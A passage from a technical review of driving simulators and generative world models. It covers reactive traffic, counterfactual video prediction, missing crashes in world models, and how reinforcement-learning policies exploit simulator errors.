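The rules also cover only part of the scene. In nuPlan, IDM cars follow the centre of their lane, so they can't swerve around a stopped car. Pedestrians and cyclists still follow their recorded paths because nuPlan's developers considered their behaviour "often uncooperative and thus hard to model". If the policy stops on a crossing that the human driver had cleared, a pedestrian may walk into the side of the car.

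Rule-based traffic can differ from the recording even when the ego vehicle does exactly what the human did. *CaRL* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning for driving, reports that recorded human driving scores 93.5 out of 100 on nuPlan in replayed traffic but only 80.3 in rule-based IDM traffic. In IDM traffic, the other cars no longer move as they did when the human responded to them.

*nuPlan-R* (2025) replaces the IDM with a traffic model learned from data and compares scores on a random set of scenes and a hard set.

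| Driver | Random scenes: IDM / learned traffic | Hard scenes: IDM / learned traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded human drive | 75.9 / 94.3 | 68.8 / 85.9 |
| PDM-Closed, rule-based | 91.6 / 90.6 | 75.2 / 67.3 |
| PlanTF, trained by imitation | 78.9 / 85.0 | 60.3 / 73.4 |

On the hard scenes, PDM-Closed beats PlanTF by 15 points in IDM traffic but loses to it by six in learned traffic. The choice of traffic model can therefore change which policy scores higher, and reinforcement learning would favour whichever driving style suits the simulator's traffic.

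The human drive's higher score suggests that the learned traffic is closer to the recordings. It doesn't prove that the traffic reacts realistically, because the human drive also scores high in log replay, where the traffic doesn't react to the simulated car.

### Learned traffic that expects to control everyone

Learned traffic models usually predict the movements of all road users in a scene, including the ego vehicle. To train a policy, the simulator has to let the policy drive the ego vehicle instead of the model. *Beyond Simulation* (Schofield, Elmahgiubi and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens to the other traffic when the model no longer controls one car.

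In one scene, a traffic light turns yellow. When the model TrafficBots V1.5 controls every road user, it moves the ego vehicle through the junction and the car behind follows. The human driver had stopped. When the researchers made the ego vehicle repeat the human's stop, the car behind still drove on and hit it, the same kind of false crash that log replay produces. The car behind behaved as though the ego vehicle were carrying out the model's plan, despite the visible braking.

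To measure how common such failures are, Schofield and colleagues simulated each scene twice, first with the model controlling all road users and then with the ego vehicle on its recorded path. They scored realism using a measure from the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a public competition for traffic models. The measure is based on how probable the recorded behaviour is under the simulated futures, and it combines nine quantities, including speed, acceleration, collisions, time to collision and distance to the road edge.

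Let $M_i$ be the realism of scene $i$ when the model controls everyone and $\hat M_i$ the realism when the ego vehicle follows its recorded path. The superscript *sim* means that the score leaves out the ego vehicle. The simulation confusion rate is the share of $N$ scenes in which realism falls by more than a threshold $\tau$ on either score:

$$C_s=\frac{1}{N}\,\Bigl|\bigl\{i:\;M_i-\hat M_i>\tau\;\text{ or }\;M_i^{sim}-\hat M_i^{sim}>\tau\bigr\}\Bigr|$$

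Realism needs to be scored both with and without the ego vehicle. Including the ego vehicle captures collisions with it, but also raises the replay score because its recorded path is perfectly realistic by definition. Leaving it out removes this advantage. A second measure, the policy confusion rate, counts scenes in which the other traffic becomes more realistic when the ego vehicle follows the recording. Such an improvement suggests that the model's driving of the ego vehicle had made the other traffic less realistic.

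Schofield and colleagues used 4,393 scenes to analyse TrafficBots and a threshold of 0.05 to compare the models.

| Traffic model | Realism score | Simulation confusion | Policy confusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrafficBots V1.5 | 0.662 | 16.7% | 6.4% |
| GUMP | 0.702 | 35.6% | 6.3% |
| SMART | 0.746 | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| TrafficBots with control dropout | 0.655 | 7.2% | 0.3% |

GUMP has a better realism score than TrafficBots but about twice the confusion rate, so a developer who chose between them by the competition's measure would get the worse training environment. The competition also may not score the cars that matter most to the ego vehicle. When Schofield and colleagues added all the cars that affect how the ego vehicle drives, TrafficBots' confusion rate rose to 24.8 per cent.

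They attribute the problem to how the models are trained. TrafficBots and GUMP train on rollouts in which they control every road user, so they can learn to produce futures in which all the cars cooperate. SMART learns to predict the next movement from recorded history, where it controls nobody, and its results barely change when the ego vehicle follows the recording. Control dropout trains the other models with some road users they don't control. During training, a road user has a 10 per cent chance of following its recording, and the model has to predict the traffic around it. This cut TrafficBots' confusion rate by more than half with almost no loss of realism.

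These numbers come from a fairly easy test, because the ego vehicle still drives as a human did in that scene. A policy early in reinforcement learning does things that no recorded driver did. A low confusion rate also shows only that changing the driver made little difference, so a model that reacted badly both times could pass. Schofield and colleagues expect simulator errors to make policies overly cautious or discourage them from stopping at junctions, but they didn't test this by training a policy.

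### When reactions don't show in the image

A car's reaction also has to be visible to the policy. Hu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Making the World React Realistically*, point out that most reconstructions store a car's brake lights and indicators as fixed colours. So if a traffic model makes the car ahead brake where the recorded car didn't, its brake lights stay off. Their simulator turns on the brake lights when the car's planned braking exceeds a threshold, and starts the indicator before a lane change is visible. The lights affected the ego vehicle's driving in a quarter of the test scenes.

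Hu and colleagues also trained the simulated cars that surround a driving policy that sees rendered images. These cars learned first from recordings, then by reinforcement learning that rewarded the kinds of interaction that were common in real logs but too rare in the simulation. This reduced the difference from real interactions across time to collision, peak acceleration and relative speed by 85 per cent compared with the best earlier system. But these results compare overall distributions, so individual reactions could still be wrong.

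### Motion generated with the video

A generative world model can produce other road users' reactions and the images together. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* doesn't do this in its closed-loop set-up, where the model draws other cars along supplied paths. If those paths come from a recording, the other cars don't react to the simulated car, just as in log replay.

*BirdDreams* (Seo, Seo et al., 2026) adapts OmniDreams to generate the motion of other road users too. The model produces the front-camera video alongside a simple overhead video in which roads are lines and vehicles are boxes. The networks that generate the two videos exchange information at every layer. Traffic movements should be easier to learn from the overhead view because its scale is constant and it separates cars that hide one another in the camera image. In one example, the ego vehicle cuts into a lane and the car behind slows down.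 With another random draw, the same ego path can end in a collision or a near miss.

In the braking example, the following car is also outside the front camera's view, so a model that generates only that view can't show whether the car reacts. BirdDreams' overhead view extends behind the ego vehicle, but the model generates it from a single front-camera image, so what it shows there is a guess. Unless another program tracks the traffic behind, a policy trained this way could learn that sudden braking carries no risk.

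*ReactDrive* predicts other road users' reactions in a separate step before generating the video. One part of the model estimates their future positions and speeds from the recent video and the ego vehicle's planned path, and the video generator uses these estimates. Removing this step raised the estimated collision rate in edited lane changes from 0.48 to 0.90 per cent, but slightly improved the Fréchet inception distance, from 23.64 to 23.47.

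The design has two weaknesses as a model of human drivers. For a given history and ego path, it produces a single estimate of how other road users will move, although a real driver might yield or speed up. It also uses the ego vehicle's whole future path, so in principle a neighbouring car could slow down before the ego vehicle starts to move over. Some of the reduction in collisions may also be unrealistic, if the model leaves out crashes that should happen.

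*CausalDrive* (2026) lets the engineer choose how other drivers react by changing a text prompt. With the same opening scene and ego path, one prompt makes them yield politely and another makes them rush ahead. This is useful for exposing a policy to both cases, but engineers still need real data to determine how often each should occur.

### A plausible future and the one that would have happened

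Engineers often want to know what would have happened in a particular recorded episode, such as a near miss, if the ego vehicle had acted differently. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) shows that current world models do not predict this when they receive only the opening video and the new action.

Suppose the ego vehicle approaches a side street in a recording, a red car then pulls out, and we want to know what the camera would have recorded if the ego vehicle had accelerated. Let $H$ be the recording before the action changes, $F^+$ the rest of the recording, $a'$ the new action and $Y$ the future video. A world model normally samples from $p(Y\mid H,a')$, which gives a plausible future under the new action. Answering our question requires $p(Y_{a'}\mid H,F^+)$, where $Y_{a'}$ is the video that the new action would have produced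 in the same world. That world includes the red car, which appears only in $F^+$.

Let $w$ stand for the state of the world, including facts that the history doesn't reveal. Both predictions average over the worlds that might be the real one, but they draw those worlds from different distributions. The plausible future is the average on the left, and the future of this episode is the one on the right:

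$$\mathbb{E}_{w\sim p(w\mid H)}\bigl[p(Y\mid w,a')\bigr]\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}_{w\sim p(w\mid H,F^+)}\bigl[p(Y\mid w,a')\bigr]$$

For example, if a car pulls out at one in 20 junctions that look like this one, an accurate world model would show a car pulling out in about 5 per cent of its samples. But in the recording the car did pull out, so it should do so in every sample.

In causal theory, counterfactual inference has three steps. Abduction uses the history and the rest of the recording to infer the state of the world, such as whether a car is waiting in a side street. Action replaces what the ego vehicle did with an alternative. Prediction then works out what would have followed in that same world.

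Even when any plausible future would do, a world model may change the scene to fit the car's action. Zhang and colleagues note that a prediction based on an action equals the effect of *choosing* that action only if the recorded action reveals nothing about the world beyond what the history shows. GAIA-2, for example, turned a traffic light green for a car setting off. Similarly, if the policy brakes for no reason, the model might generate an obstacle, which would make the policy's mistake look like good judgement.

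### Testing against the true counterfactual

Nobody can repeat a real drive with only one action changed, so Zhang and colleagues built their test in CARLA. It contains 186 cases from 72 starting arrangements in three towns. A car emerges from a side street in 60 cases, cuts in ahead in 45 and brakes ahead in 81. The researchers ran each case three times:

- With the original ego path and the event, to produce the recording.
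- With the changed ego path and the event, to produce the true counterfactual $P$.
- With the changed ego path but without the event, to produce a reference video $U$.

Each video has 1.5 seconds of shared history and one second to predict. In that second, the ego vehicle travels 1.6 or 0.4 times its original distance, or stops immediately.

To score a prediction $\hat Y$, an image network measures its similarity $s$ to each reference video. The difference $\Delta(\hat Y)=s(\hat Y,P)-s(\hat Y,U)$ shows which one it resembles more, and the recovered fraction puts this on a common scale:

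$$\mathrm{Rec}(\hat Y)=\frac{\Delta(\hat Y)-\Delta(U)}{\Delta(P)-\Delta(U)}$$

A score of 0 means the prediction matches the video without the event, 1 means it matches the true counterfactual, and 0.5 means it is equally similar to both. The researchers tested Vista, a diffusion model, and DrivingWorld, which predicts image tokens one after another. The table gives results using the image network DINOv2. "Direct" is the model's normal prediction, and "repaired" is a prediction that also uses the rest of the recording.

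| Event | Vista: direct / repaired | DrivingWorld: direct / repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Car emerges from side street | 0.29 / 0.75 | 0.25 / 0.74 |
| Car cuts in | 0.45 / 0.73 | 0.39 / 0.67 |
| Car ahead brakes | 0.50 / 0.59 | 0.37 / 0.55 |
| All cases | 0.38 / 0.70 | 0.31 / 0.67 |

A second image network, CLIP, gave similar overall results, improving from 0.33 to 0.65 for Vista and from 0.24 to 0.64 for DrivingWorld. The braking cases are harder to interpret because accelerating towards a car makes it look larger in the image, much as it would if that car had braked.

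The repair needs no training. A depth network first turns the recorded frames into coloured 3D points. The method then projects these points into the view from the camera's new position at each moment, so the red car appears in the right place. The world model fills in areas the recording never showed, and a final step restores the projected pixels and blends the edges.

Nearly all of the recovered event comes from moving the recorded pixels. The scores were already 0.68 for Vista and 0.67 for DrivingWorld before the world model filled the gaps. Filling and blending mainly improved the image, reducing Vista's LPIPS error from 0.195 to 0.169. Vista's direct prediction had an error of 0.423.

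The recovered fraction also depends on where the pixels come from. Frames from half a second earlier scored only about 0.4. Frames from a different case with a similar event scored 0.62 and 0.64 despite an LPIPS error above 0.55, so the metric partly measures whether the frames show the right kind of event.

The test shows that engineers can't rely on an opening video and a new action to recreate a recorded near miss. The low direct scores don't mean that Vista and DrivingWorld are bad at prediction. The opening video often gave no sign that the event was coming, and neither model received the later frames. CARLA's images also differ from the models' training footage, which may have lowered their scores.

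The study doesn't test how other road users react. The other cars follow fixed scripts, so the researchers know the true counterfactual. They justify leaving out reactions by limiting the prediction to one second, about as long as drivers take to perceive and respond to a change. Over a longer period, the repair would make the same error as log replay. In their example, a pedestrian who would have stopped if the ego vehicle had slowed down keeps walking.

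To recreate a longer episode, a simulator would have to infer what the other driver intended from the recording, then let that driver respond to the new situation. For example, the red car would still start to pull out, but its driver might stop after seeing the ego vehicle accelerate. The repair also takes about 90 seconds per second of video with Vista and needs a finished recording, so it is better suited to studying past incidents than to large-scale reinforcement learning.

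### Evidence on reactions

*ReactDrive* acknowledges that recordings never show how other road users would have responded if the ego car had acted differently. Its reaction model learns only from recorded ego paths, and its main numerical test of other cars' motion also uses the recorded path. To evaluate reactions to changed ego actions, it relies on human viewers, who watched pairs of videos and preferred ReactDrive's reactions in 96.0 per cent of 623 comparisons with five other models.

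Seo and colleagues ran a similar study, in which 25 people made 375 comparisons between BirdDreams and a version of OmniDreams that also had to generate the traffic's motion. Viewers preferred BirdDreams in 57 per cent of comparisons and OmniDreams in 24 per cent. They reported a missing reaction in 11 per cent of all comparisons for BirdDreams and 19 per cent for OmniDreams. Both figures probably understate how often reactions were missing, because viewers listed faults only in the video they liked less. Viewers reported a missing reaction in nearly half of the comparisons that BirdDreams lost.

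Viewers can recognise a car that drives through another or ignores a cut-in. They are much less likely to notice a driver responding after 0.6 seconds instead of 1.2, although this changes the stopping distance by six metres at 36 km/h. They also cannot tell from one video whether drivers yield in 80 per cent of such situations or 40 per cent, and a policy needs roughly the right proportions to learn when to merge.

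Company claims add little evidence. According to ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International, Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, praised the control GAIA-1 offers over how other road users react to the ego vehicle, but gave no measurements.

None of these studies compares how simulated and real people react to the same unexpected action. Researchers could do this on a test track by having a lead car brake at random moments in front of many drivers, then comparing the drivers' reaction times and braking with the simulator's predictions. Merging and yielding would need similar experiments, perhaps with people at the controls of a driving simulator to avoid injuries.

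## What do world models show when a crash is about to happen?

Another driver's reaction can prevent a crash only if it comes early enough. Half a second before hitting an obstacle, a car travelling at 50 km/h is about seven metres away, and full braking shortens the distance it covers in that time by only about one metre. A simulator should show a crash in this case, but generative world models trained on ordinary driving mostly don't show one.

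### Why recorded driving ends well

Public driving datasets such as nuScenes and NAVSIM contain almost no collisions. Crashes are rare, nobody can stage them in traffic, and the drivers of the recording cars resolve most conflicts before they escalate. Even the dangerous moments that are recorded nearly always end safely. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models*, a study from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, calls this survivorship bias, because the model learns about danger only from encounters that everyone survived. *AD-R1* (2025) calls the result optimistic bias.

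More recordings of the same kind wouldn't help, because drivers choose their actions in response to what they see. Imagine 1,000 recordings of a car approaching someone at the kerb. In 900 of them the person waits and the driver carries on, and in the other 100 the person steps out and the driver brakes. No recording shows the driver carrying on when the person steps out, so a model that fits the data perfectly will predict that the person waits whenever the car carries on. In reality, a policy that always carries on would encounter someone in the road one time in ten. GAIA-2's green traffic light came from the same kind of correlation.

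### A hundred crashes

The Wisconsin researchers measured the bias using 100 dashcam videos from MM-AU, a public collection of accident footage, and in each video the recording car crashes. The researchers started predictions about 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 seconds before each impact. Every world model received a single frame and the car's recorded path, but no information about how other road users would move. It then generated 25 frames covering about four seconds. People watched the generated videos in random order, without seeing the models' names, and labelled each one as a crash or no crash.

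The researchers tested two openly available driving world models, Vista (2024) and GEM (2025), and their own "neutral world model". They built theirs by training Stable Video Diffusion, a general video model, on nuScenes and MM-AU together. Crash clips made up 41 per cent of the training samples.

They also changed the training loss. An ordinary loss counts every part of the picture equally, so a pedestrian who covers a tiny part of it hardly matters. Theirs gives the areas around other road users extra weight:

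$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\lambda(s)\sum W\,(\hat z-z)^2\Bigr],\qquad W=1+q\,\bar A$$

Here $z$ is a number in the compressed real video, $\hat z$ is the model's estimate of it, and $\lambda(s)$ adjusts for the noise level $s$. The term $\bar A$ is largest where a road user's box lies, and $q$ is 1 for frames where the model receives the boxes and 0 otherwise.

| Model | Crash shown, 0.5 s before a real one | Crash shown in calm MM-AU clips | Score when choosing between two paths |
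|---|---|---|---|
| Vista | 9% | 2% | 0.637 |
| GEM | 12% | 2% | not tested |
| Neutral world model | 86% | 8% | 0.783 |

With 100 clips, the 95 per cent confidence intervals are about 5 to 16 per cent for Vista and 78 to 91 per cent for the new model, so chance can't explain the difference. The result also contradicts a claim by Vista's developers, quoted by Zhang and colleagues, that Vista can "predict the counterfactual consequences caused by abnormal actions".

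A missing crash is stronger evidence of bias half a second before impact than two seconds before, because the other driver has much less chance of getting out of the way.

The comparison favours the new model, though, because it had been trained on 6,194 crash clips from the same collection, while Vista and GEM had probably not been trained on footage from it. The models also had to work from a still image, which doesn't show how fast the car ahead is moving. If Vista shows that car keeping its distance, that may be a reasonable prediction for an ordinary road.

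The new model could also have inferred the outcome from the recorded path. It receives four points on the path, which the study's timings put at roughly 0.8, 1.7, 2.5 and 3.3 seconds after the start. When the prediction starts half a second before impact, all four points come after the crash and may show a car that has stopped suddenly or lurched sideways. A model trained on thousands of crashes could learn to recognise such a path, while one that has never trained on a crash might treat it as hard braking and draw a car that stops in time. The researchers smoothed the paths over many frames, which weakens the clue but probably doesn't remove it.

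The study doesn't include a version of the new model trained without the accident videos, so it doesn't show how much they contributed. It measures the effect of the extra loss weight only on how well other vehicles and pedestrians follow supplied boxes. The accident videos are still the most likely reason for such a large difference.

### How the crash disappears

The researchers sorted the crash-free videos by how the model avoided the collision. For both Vista and GEM, the most common way was for the ego vehicle to leave the path it was supposed to follow, for example by slowing down or stopping. In another common group, the gap to the other car stopped closing or the whole scene froze. These two groups made up nearly two thirds of the 100 scenes for each model. In the rest, the other road user swerved, changed speed or faded out of the picture.

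In one recording, a van crosses the ego vehicle's path and the two collide. In Vista's generated video the van vanished, and in GEM's the ego vehicle stopped. In another recording, the ego vehicle runs into the car ahead. That car kept pace with the ego vehicle in Vista's video and accelerated away in GEM's.

How much this matters depends on where the simulator gets its reward. If a separate program tracks every car's position, as in OmniDreams' closed-loop set-up, it will register the collision even if the video shows the ego vehicle stopping short. The policy then receives a penalty for a crash that its camera images don't contain, which is confusing but doesn't encourage the dangerous action. If the reward comes from the video, the policy receives no penalty for that action.

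The new model is good at drawing dangerous movements that another program supplies. In 158 nuScenes scenes, the researchers used a scenario generator to put another road user on a collision course and gave the model the resulting boxes. When they moved a vehicle's boxes sideways, the vehicle in the video moved 96 per cent as far. Pedestrians moved 84 per cent as far, so one who should step two metres into the lane might appear to step only about 1.7. Engineers can therefore stage a crash in such a model fairly reliably, even when the model wouldn't have predicted one.

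### Choosing between two paths

The researchers next tested whether a model that shows crashes also leads to better decisions. The model generates one video for each path the car could take, a detector finds the other road users in it, and a formula scores the result:

$$R=S\cdot\frac{5M+5P+2C}{12}$$

$M$ is the safety margin, $P$ is suitable progress and $C$ is comfort, each between 0 and 1. The factor $S$ is 1 unless another road user comes within half a metre. If that happens after $t_c$ seconds of the four-second video, $S$ is $0.5\,t_c/4$. A near-contact after two thirds of a second gives an $S$ of 0.083, which removes nearly all of the reward.

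In each of the main test's 200 NAVSIM scenes, two published policies, ExploreVLA and AutoVLA, each proposed a path. The test included only scenes where one path scored above 0.9 on NAVSIM's own measure and the other below 0.2. Always choosing the better path would give an average score of 0.959. Choosing with Vista's videos gave 0.637, and choosing with the new model's videos gave 0.783.

A coin toss would score between 0.48 and 0.58 on these scenes. By the same arithmetic, Vista led to the right choice in roughly 58 to 66 per cent of scenes, only a little better than chance. With the new model, the figure was roughly 77 to 82 per cent, so the choice was still the failing path about one time in five.

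It's hard to tell where the remaining errors come from. *BranchDrive* (2026), a dataset for testing driving predictions, points out that a wrong choice can come from a wrong prediction of the future, a wrong estimate of the reward or a faulty comparison. It separates these by running the candidate actions in CARLA and recording the outcomes. In the NAVSIM test, some errors may come from the reward, which has no term for leaving the road although NAVSIM penalises that. NAVSIM's scores can also be wrong, since its traffic doesn't react to the ego vehicle.

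The researchers then drove a van towards a pedestrian dummy that a person pulled across the road on a wheeled cart. They ran six trials, some in snow and some with the dummy coming out from behind a parked vehicle. From each trial they took five frames from before the dummy began to cross, when the right choice was to keep driving, and five from after, when the right choice was to brake. Neither model had trained on these recordings.

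Before the dummy started crossing, Vista led to the correct choice in all 30 frames and the new model in 27. Once the dummy was crossing, Vista led to braking in only 30 per cent of frames, and the new model in all of them. In one of these frames, the new model's videos gave a reward of 0.06 for driving on and 0.98 for braking. Vista's videos gave 0.75 for driving on and 0.59 for braking, because in its video the dummy stayed at about the same distance while the van moved forward.

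This is a useful but small check on real images from a new camera. Ten frames from one trial look much alike, so the 60 frames are closer to six observations. The van approached at about 7 to 14 km/h, much slower than most traffic. A simple rule to brake whenever someone is in the road ahead might have done as well as the new model.

The new model takes 23 seconds to generate a four-second video from a single camera, so a car couldn't use it to choose a path while driving. The researchers also didn't train a policy with it, which would be a harder test because the policy could exploit the model's errors.

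### Adding dangerous driving from CARLA

Engineers can also get dangerous examples from a game engine, where crashes harm no one. *ReSim* (Yang, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) combines about four million clips of ordinary driving video and 85,000 NAVSIM clips with 88,000 clips from the CARLA simulator. In roughly half of the CARLA clips, a competent program drives for one second and then a reckless one takes over for four. It might turn off the road, force its way into another lane, or disable the brakes and accelerate into the car ahead. Only about 1% of all the clips show such driving.

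Unlike the models in the Wisconsin test, ReSim can infer how fast other cars are moving, because it receives nine past frames. During training, it always receives the planned path with CARLA clips, but often not with NAVSIM clips. Having the path with every CARLA clip should teach it to connect a crash with the action that caused it. Without the path, it might learn that ordinary cars suddenly veer off the road.

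Yang and colleagues also trained a version without the CARLA clips, the kind of comparison missing from the Wisconsin study. They used 540 samples from the Waymo Open Dataset to test how closely the video followed a recorded human path. They tested the choice between two policies' paths on 300 NAVSIM scenes where one policy succeeded and the other failed. A separate network, trained on CARLA's driving scores, estimated the reward from ReSim's video.

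| | Path error (lower is better) | NAVSIM score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Vista | 1.89 | 59.2 |
| ReSim without CARLA clips | 1.18 | 69.7 |
| ReSim | 0.86 | 74.1 |
| Real video, or a perfect chooser | 0.58 | 94.2 |

The CARLA clips reduced the path error by 27 per cent and raised the NAVSIM score by 4.4 points. That's a solid gain from a small amount of extra data, but ReSim kept most of its 14.9-point lead over Vista without the clips. Averaging the two candidate paths, with no world model, scored 66.8, which also beat Vista. Some of the Wisconsin model's lead over Vista may likewise come from factors other than crash data.

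To evaluate ReSim on reckless paths, Yang and colleagues relied on human viewers, who most often preferred it for both its realism and how well it followed the path. The researchers didn't count how often ReSim shows a crash that really happened. The CARLA crashes also come from the ego vehicle's own bad driving, so they teach the model little about, for example, a van that pulls out in front of a careful driver. ReSim's developers had not yet worked out how to train a policy inside it.

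### Does more crash data remove the bias?

Accident collections also have a selection bias. Every video in MM-AU contains an accident, so nearly all of its dangerous situations end in one, while nearly all of those in nuScenes end safely. A model trained on both could learn to predict a crash when dangerous footage looks like a dashcam video and a narrow escape when it looks like nuScenes.

The researchers partly checked for this with 50 calm clips from MM-AU, and the new model showed a false crash in four of them (8 per cent). With so few clips, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 19 per cent. On 100 nuScenes clips, no model exceeded 1 per cent. An hour of ordinary driving contains 900 four-second clips, so a 1 per cent rate would mean nine false crashes an hour, and an 8 per cent rate would mean 72. A policy trained on that many could learn to drive timidly.

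But the calm clips are an easy test. The researchers took the training ones from the start of each accident video, before anything had gone wrong, and the test clips also exclude the crash. Near misses are harder because they look like the last second before a crash but end safely. A model that shows a crash in 86 per cent of real crashes and also in 80 per cent of near misses would have replaced one bias with another, and the published tests wouldn't reveal it.

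The share of crash clips in the training data affects how often a world model predicts a crash. Suppose some visual sign, such as a car edging out of a side street, is ten times as common before a crash as before a safe outcome. If 41 per cent of training clips contain a crash, a well-fitted model should predict a crash 87 per cent of the time after that sign. If only one in 1,000 clips of real driving contained a crash, the correct figure would be about 1 per cent. Adding crash clips makes the model predict crashes more often, but its predictions only become accurate if engineers also correct for how often crashes really happen.

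The crash data is still useful, because a model that can't generate a collision is no help in a dangerous scene, however well its frequencies match ordinary traffic. But the researchers generated only one video per case. To show that the new model is neutral, as its name suggests, they would need to generate many videos from each of a large set of near misses and crashes, then compare how often the model predicts a collision with how often one occurred.

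### Company models

Vista and GEM are research models, and companies have more data and computing power. The nearest public evidence on companies' models comes from general video models. *A Physics-Grounded Benchmark for Multi-Agent Dynamics in World Models* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested NVIDIA's Cosmos-Predict2, Google's Veo 3.1 and two other commercial systems, Hailuo 2.3 and Seedance V1 Pro. Each model was given an opening frame with two vehicles and a text description of the crash to come, so it didn't have to predict that there would be one.

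The researchers reconstructed the vehicles' movements from the video and checked them against the laws of physics. One measure is the share of momentum that appears or disappears in the impact:

$$J_p=\frac{\bigl\lVert\sum_i m_i v_i^{+}-\sum_i m_i v_i^{-}\bigr\rVert}{\sum_i m_i\lVert v_i^{-}\rVert}$$

Here $m_i$ is a vehicle's mass, and $v_i^-$ and $v_i^+$ are its velocities just before and after contact. If a car hits a parked car of the same mass and both are stationary afterward, all the momentum has vanished and the score is 1. If the parked car instead moves off at the first car's original speed, the score is 0.

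Reference footage scored 0.31, partly because the reconstruction isn't exact. The three commercial systems scored about 0.77, and the largest version of Cosmos-Predict2 scored 0.68. In one Veo video, two vehicles nearly stop at impact and then speed up again.

A video without any contact scores 1, so these figures reflect both unrealistic physics and missing crashes. Veo would get the same score if about two thirds of its videos showed no crash and the rest showed crashes as realistic as the reference footage. Missing crashes are the more serious fault for training a policy. A collision usually ends the rollout, so the physics after impact matters only if the reward depends on the damage, as it did for the early CARLA policy.

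Chen and colleagues also trained the small version of Cosmos-Predict2 on crash videos, with extra penalties for breaking the laws of physics. The training improved the videos' appearance more than their physics. The score for whether each vehicle keeps its identity moved about 85 per cent of the way to that of the reference footage. The momentum score improved from 0.89 to 0.65, about 40 per cent of the way.

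These models are not driving simulators, but HelloWorld was built on the next version of Cosmos-Predict, and Waymo built its model on Genie 3, which is also a general video model. Veo's results suggest that broad video training may not be enough to get crashes right. Waymo's further training on its own data could have made its model more accurate about crashes or more likely to leave them out. Waymo's announcement and the GAIA-1 and GAIA-2 papers give no figures for how often the models reproduce a real collision. A company with a large fleet could run the Wisconsin test on collisions and near misses recorded by its own cameras.

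## Why do trained policies find and use a simulator's errors?

A policy trained in a faulty simulator can learn bad behaviour in two ways. In shortcut learning, it uses artefacts in the images as cues for how to act. In model exploitation, it steers into situations where the simulated outcome is better than the real one would be.

A policy that brakes for the sharper edges of cars inserted into a scene has learned a shortcut, even if every simulated event is correct. A policy that forces its way into a lane because the simulated car behind always brakes in time has exploited the model, even if it interprets every image correctly. Correcting only the images would change how the first policy drives but not the second.

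Shortcut learning does not require a reward, because an artefact that predicts the right answer can mislead even a policy trained purely by imitation. Model exploitation requires a policy whose actions affect what happens next and a training method that favours good outcomes, and closed-loop reinforcement learning has both. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* (2021) describes model exploitation as optimisation that finds places where the model is "erroneously optimistic".

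### Errors along the policy's own path

Reinforcement learning maximises the expected return in the simulator, $\hat J(\pi)$. What matters is the expected return on the road, $J(\pi)$. A standard result, which *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) derives again, says that the two differ by the simulator's one-step errors, added up along the drive:

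$$\hat J(\pi)=J(\pi)+\mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}\Bigl[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,e(s_t,a_t)\Bigr]$$

Here $e(s,a)$ is positive when the simulator's next state is better than the real one, and negative when it is worse. One state is better than another if the policy would collect a higher return from it in the simulator.

Training pushes up the left-hand side. Better driving does that by raising $J$, and so does going wherever $e$ is large and positive.

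Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh's simulation lemma, from 2002, limits how far apart the two returns can be. Let $\delta$ be the largest share of probability that the simulator puts on the wrong next states, in any state and for any action. If the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1 and the simulator computes it correctly, the lemma says

$$\bigl|\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi)\bigr|\;\le\;\frac{\gamma\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

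Rewards count for roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps ahead. The denominator is squared because an error at any of those steps can spoil the reward at all the later ones. A cloned policy's mistakes can grow with $T^2$ for the same reason.

With $\gamma=0.99$, the highest possible return is 100. If $\delta$ is one in a thousand, the simulated return is within 9.9 of the real one. If $\delta$ is one in a hundred, the bound is 99, which rules out almost nothing. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the usual proof counts the same misplaced probability more than once. Their corrected bound is just under 50 in the second case, and they give an example that reaches it. If the example were a car, it would earn a reward of 1 at every step in the simulator, but on the road each step would have a 1 per cent chance of putting it in a state where it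 earns nothing from then on, so the simulated return would be about twice the real one.

Lobel and Parr also show that a policy chosen in the simulator can fall short of the truly best policy by up to twice the bound. The simulator may undervalue the best policy and overvalue the chosen one, and the two errors add up.

All these guarantees need $\delta$ to hold in every state. But developers usually measure the simulator's error on held-out recordings, which contain only the situations that human drivers got into, whereas the sum in the first equation runs over the states the *new* policy reaches.

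*Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) proves a version of the lemma that makes this explicit. It replaces the largest error with the average error over the states and actions the policy visits in the simulator, and the factor $\gamma$ with $2\gamma$. Suppose a simulator is perfect except in hard swerves, where it is always wrong, and one recorded step in 10,000 belongs to a hard swerve. For a policy that drives like the people in the recordings, the average error is 0.0001, and the two returns differ by at most 2 points out of 100. A policy that swerves in one step out of 20 has an average error of 0.05, which raises the bound to 990 points out of 100, so it guarantees nothing. A developer can easily list the states this policy visits, but usually has no recording of what would really have followed them.

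Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, derive a guarantee that depends on the model's error on the collected data and on how far the new policy has moved from the one that collected them. The guarantee is so conservative that, taken literally, it implies that the learned model shouldn't be used at all. They therefore measured how quickly a model gets worse in practice, by training it on one policy's data and testing it on each new version of the policy as it improved. The model's error grew as the policy moved away from the data, but more slowly when the model had more training data. This is encouraging for companies with large fleets, as long as the extra hours contain new kinds of driving, since another thousand hours of straight road probably wouldn't make a simulator much better at emergency swerves.

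### A merge that pays only in simulation

A single decision is enough to see how such an error changes what a policy learns. Say the reward is +1 for merging into a gap, −20 for a crash and 0 for waiting, and that in this particular spot one merge in ten really ends in a crash. Merging is then worth

$$0.9\times 1+0.1\times(-20)=-1.1$$

and the policy should wait. Now let the simulator show only 9 per cent of those crashes, the share that Vista showed in the dashcam test, and turn the rest into successful merges. The simulated crash rate drops from 10 per cent to 0.9 per cent, and merging appears to be worth

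$$0.991\times 1+0.009\times(-20)=+0.81$$

The policy gets more reward by merging, so reinforcement learning teaches it to merge. More rollouts don't help, because averaging a thousand of them would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong value, close to 0.81.

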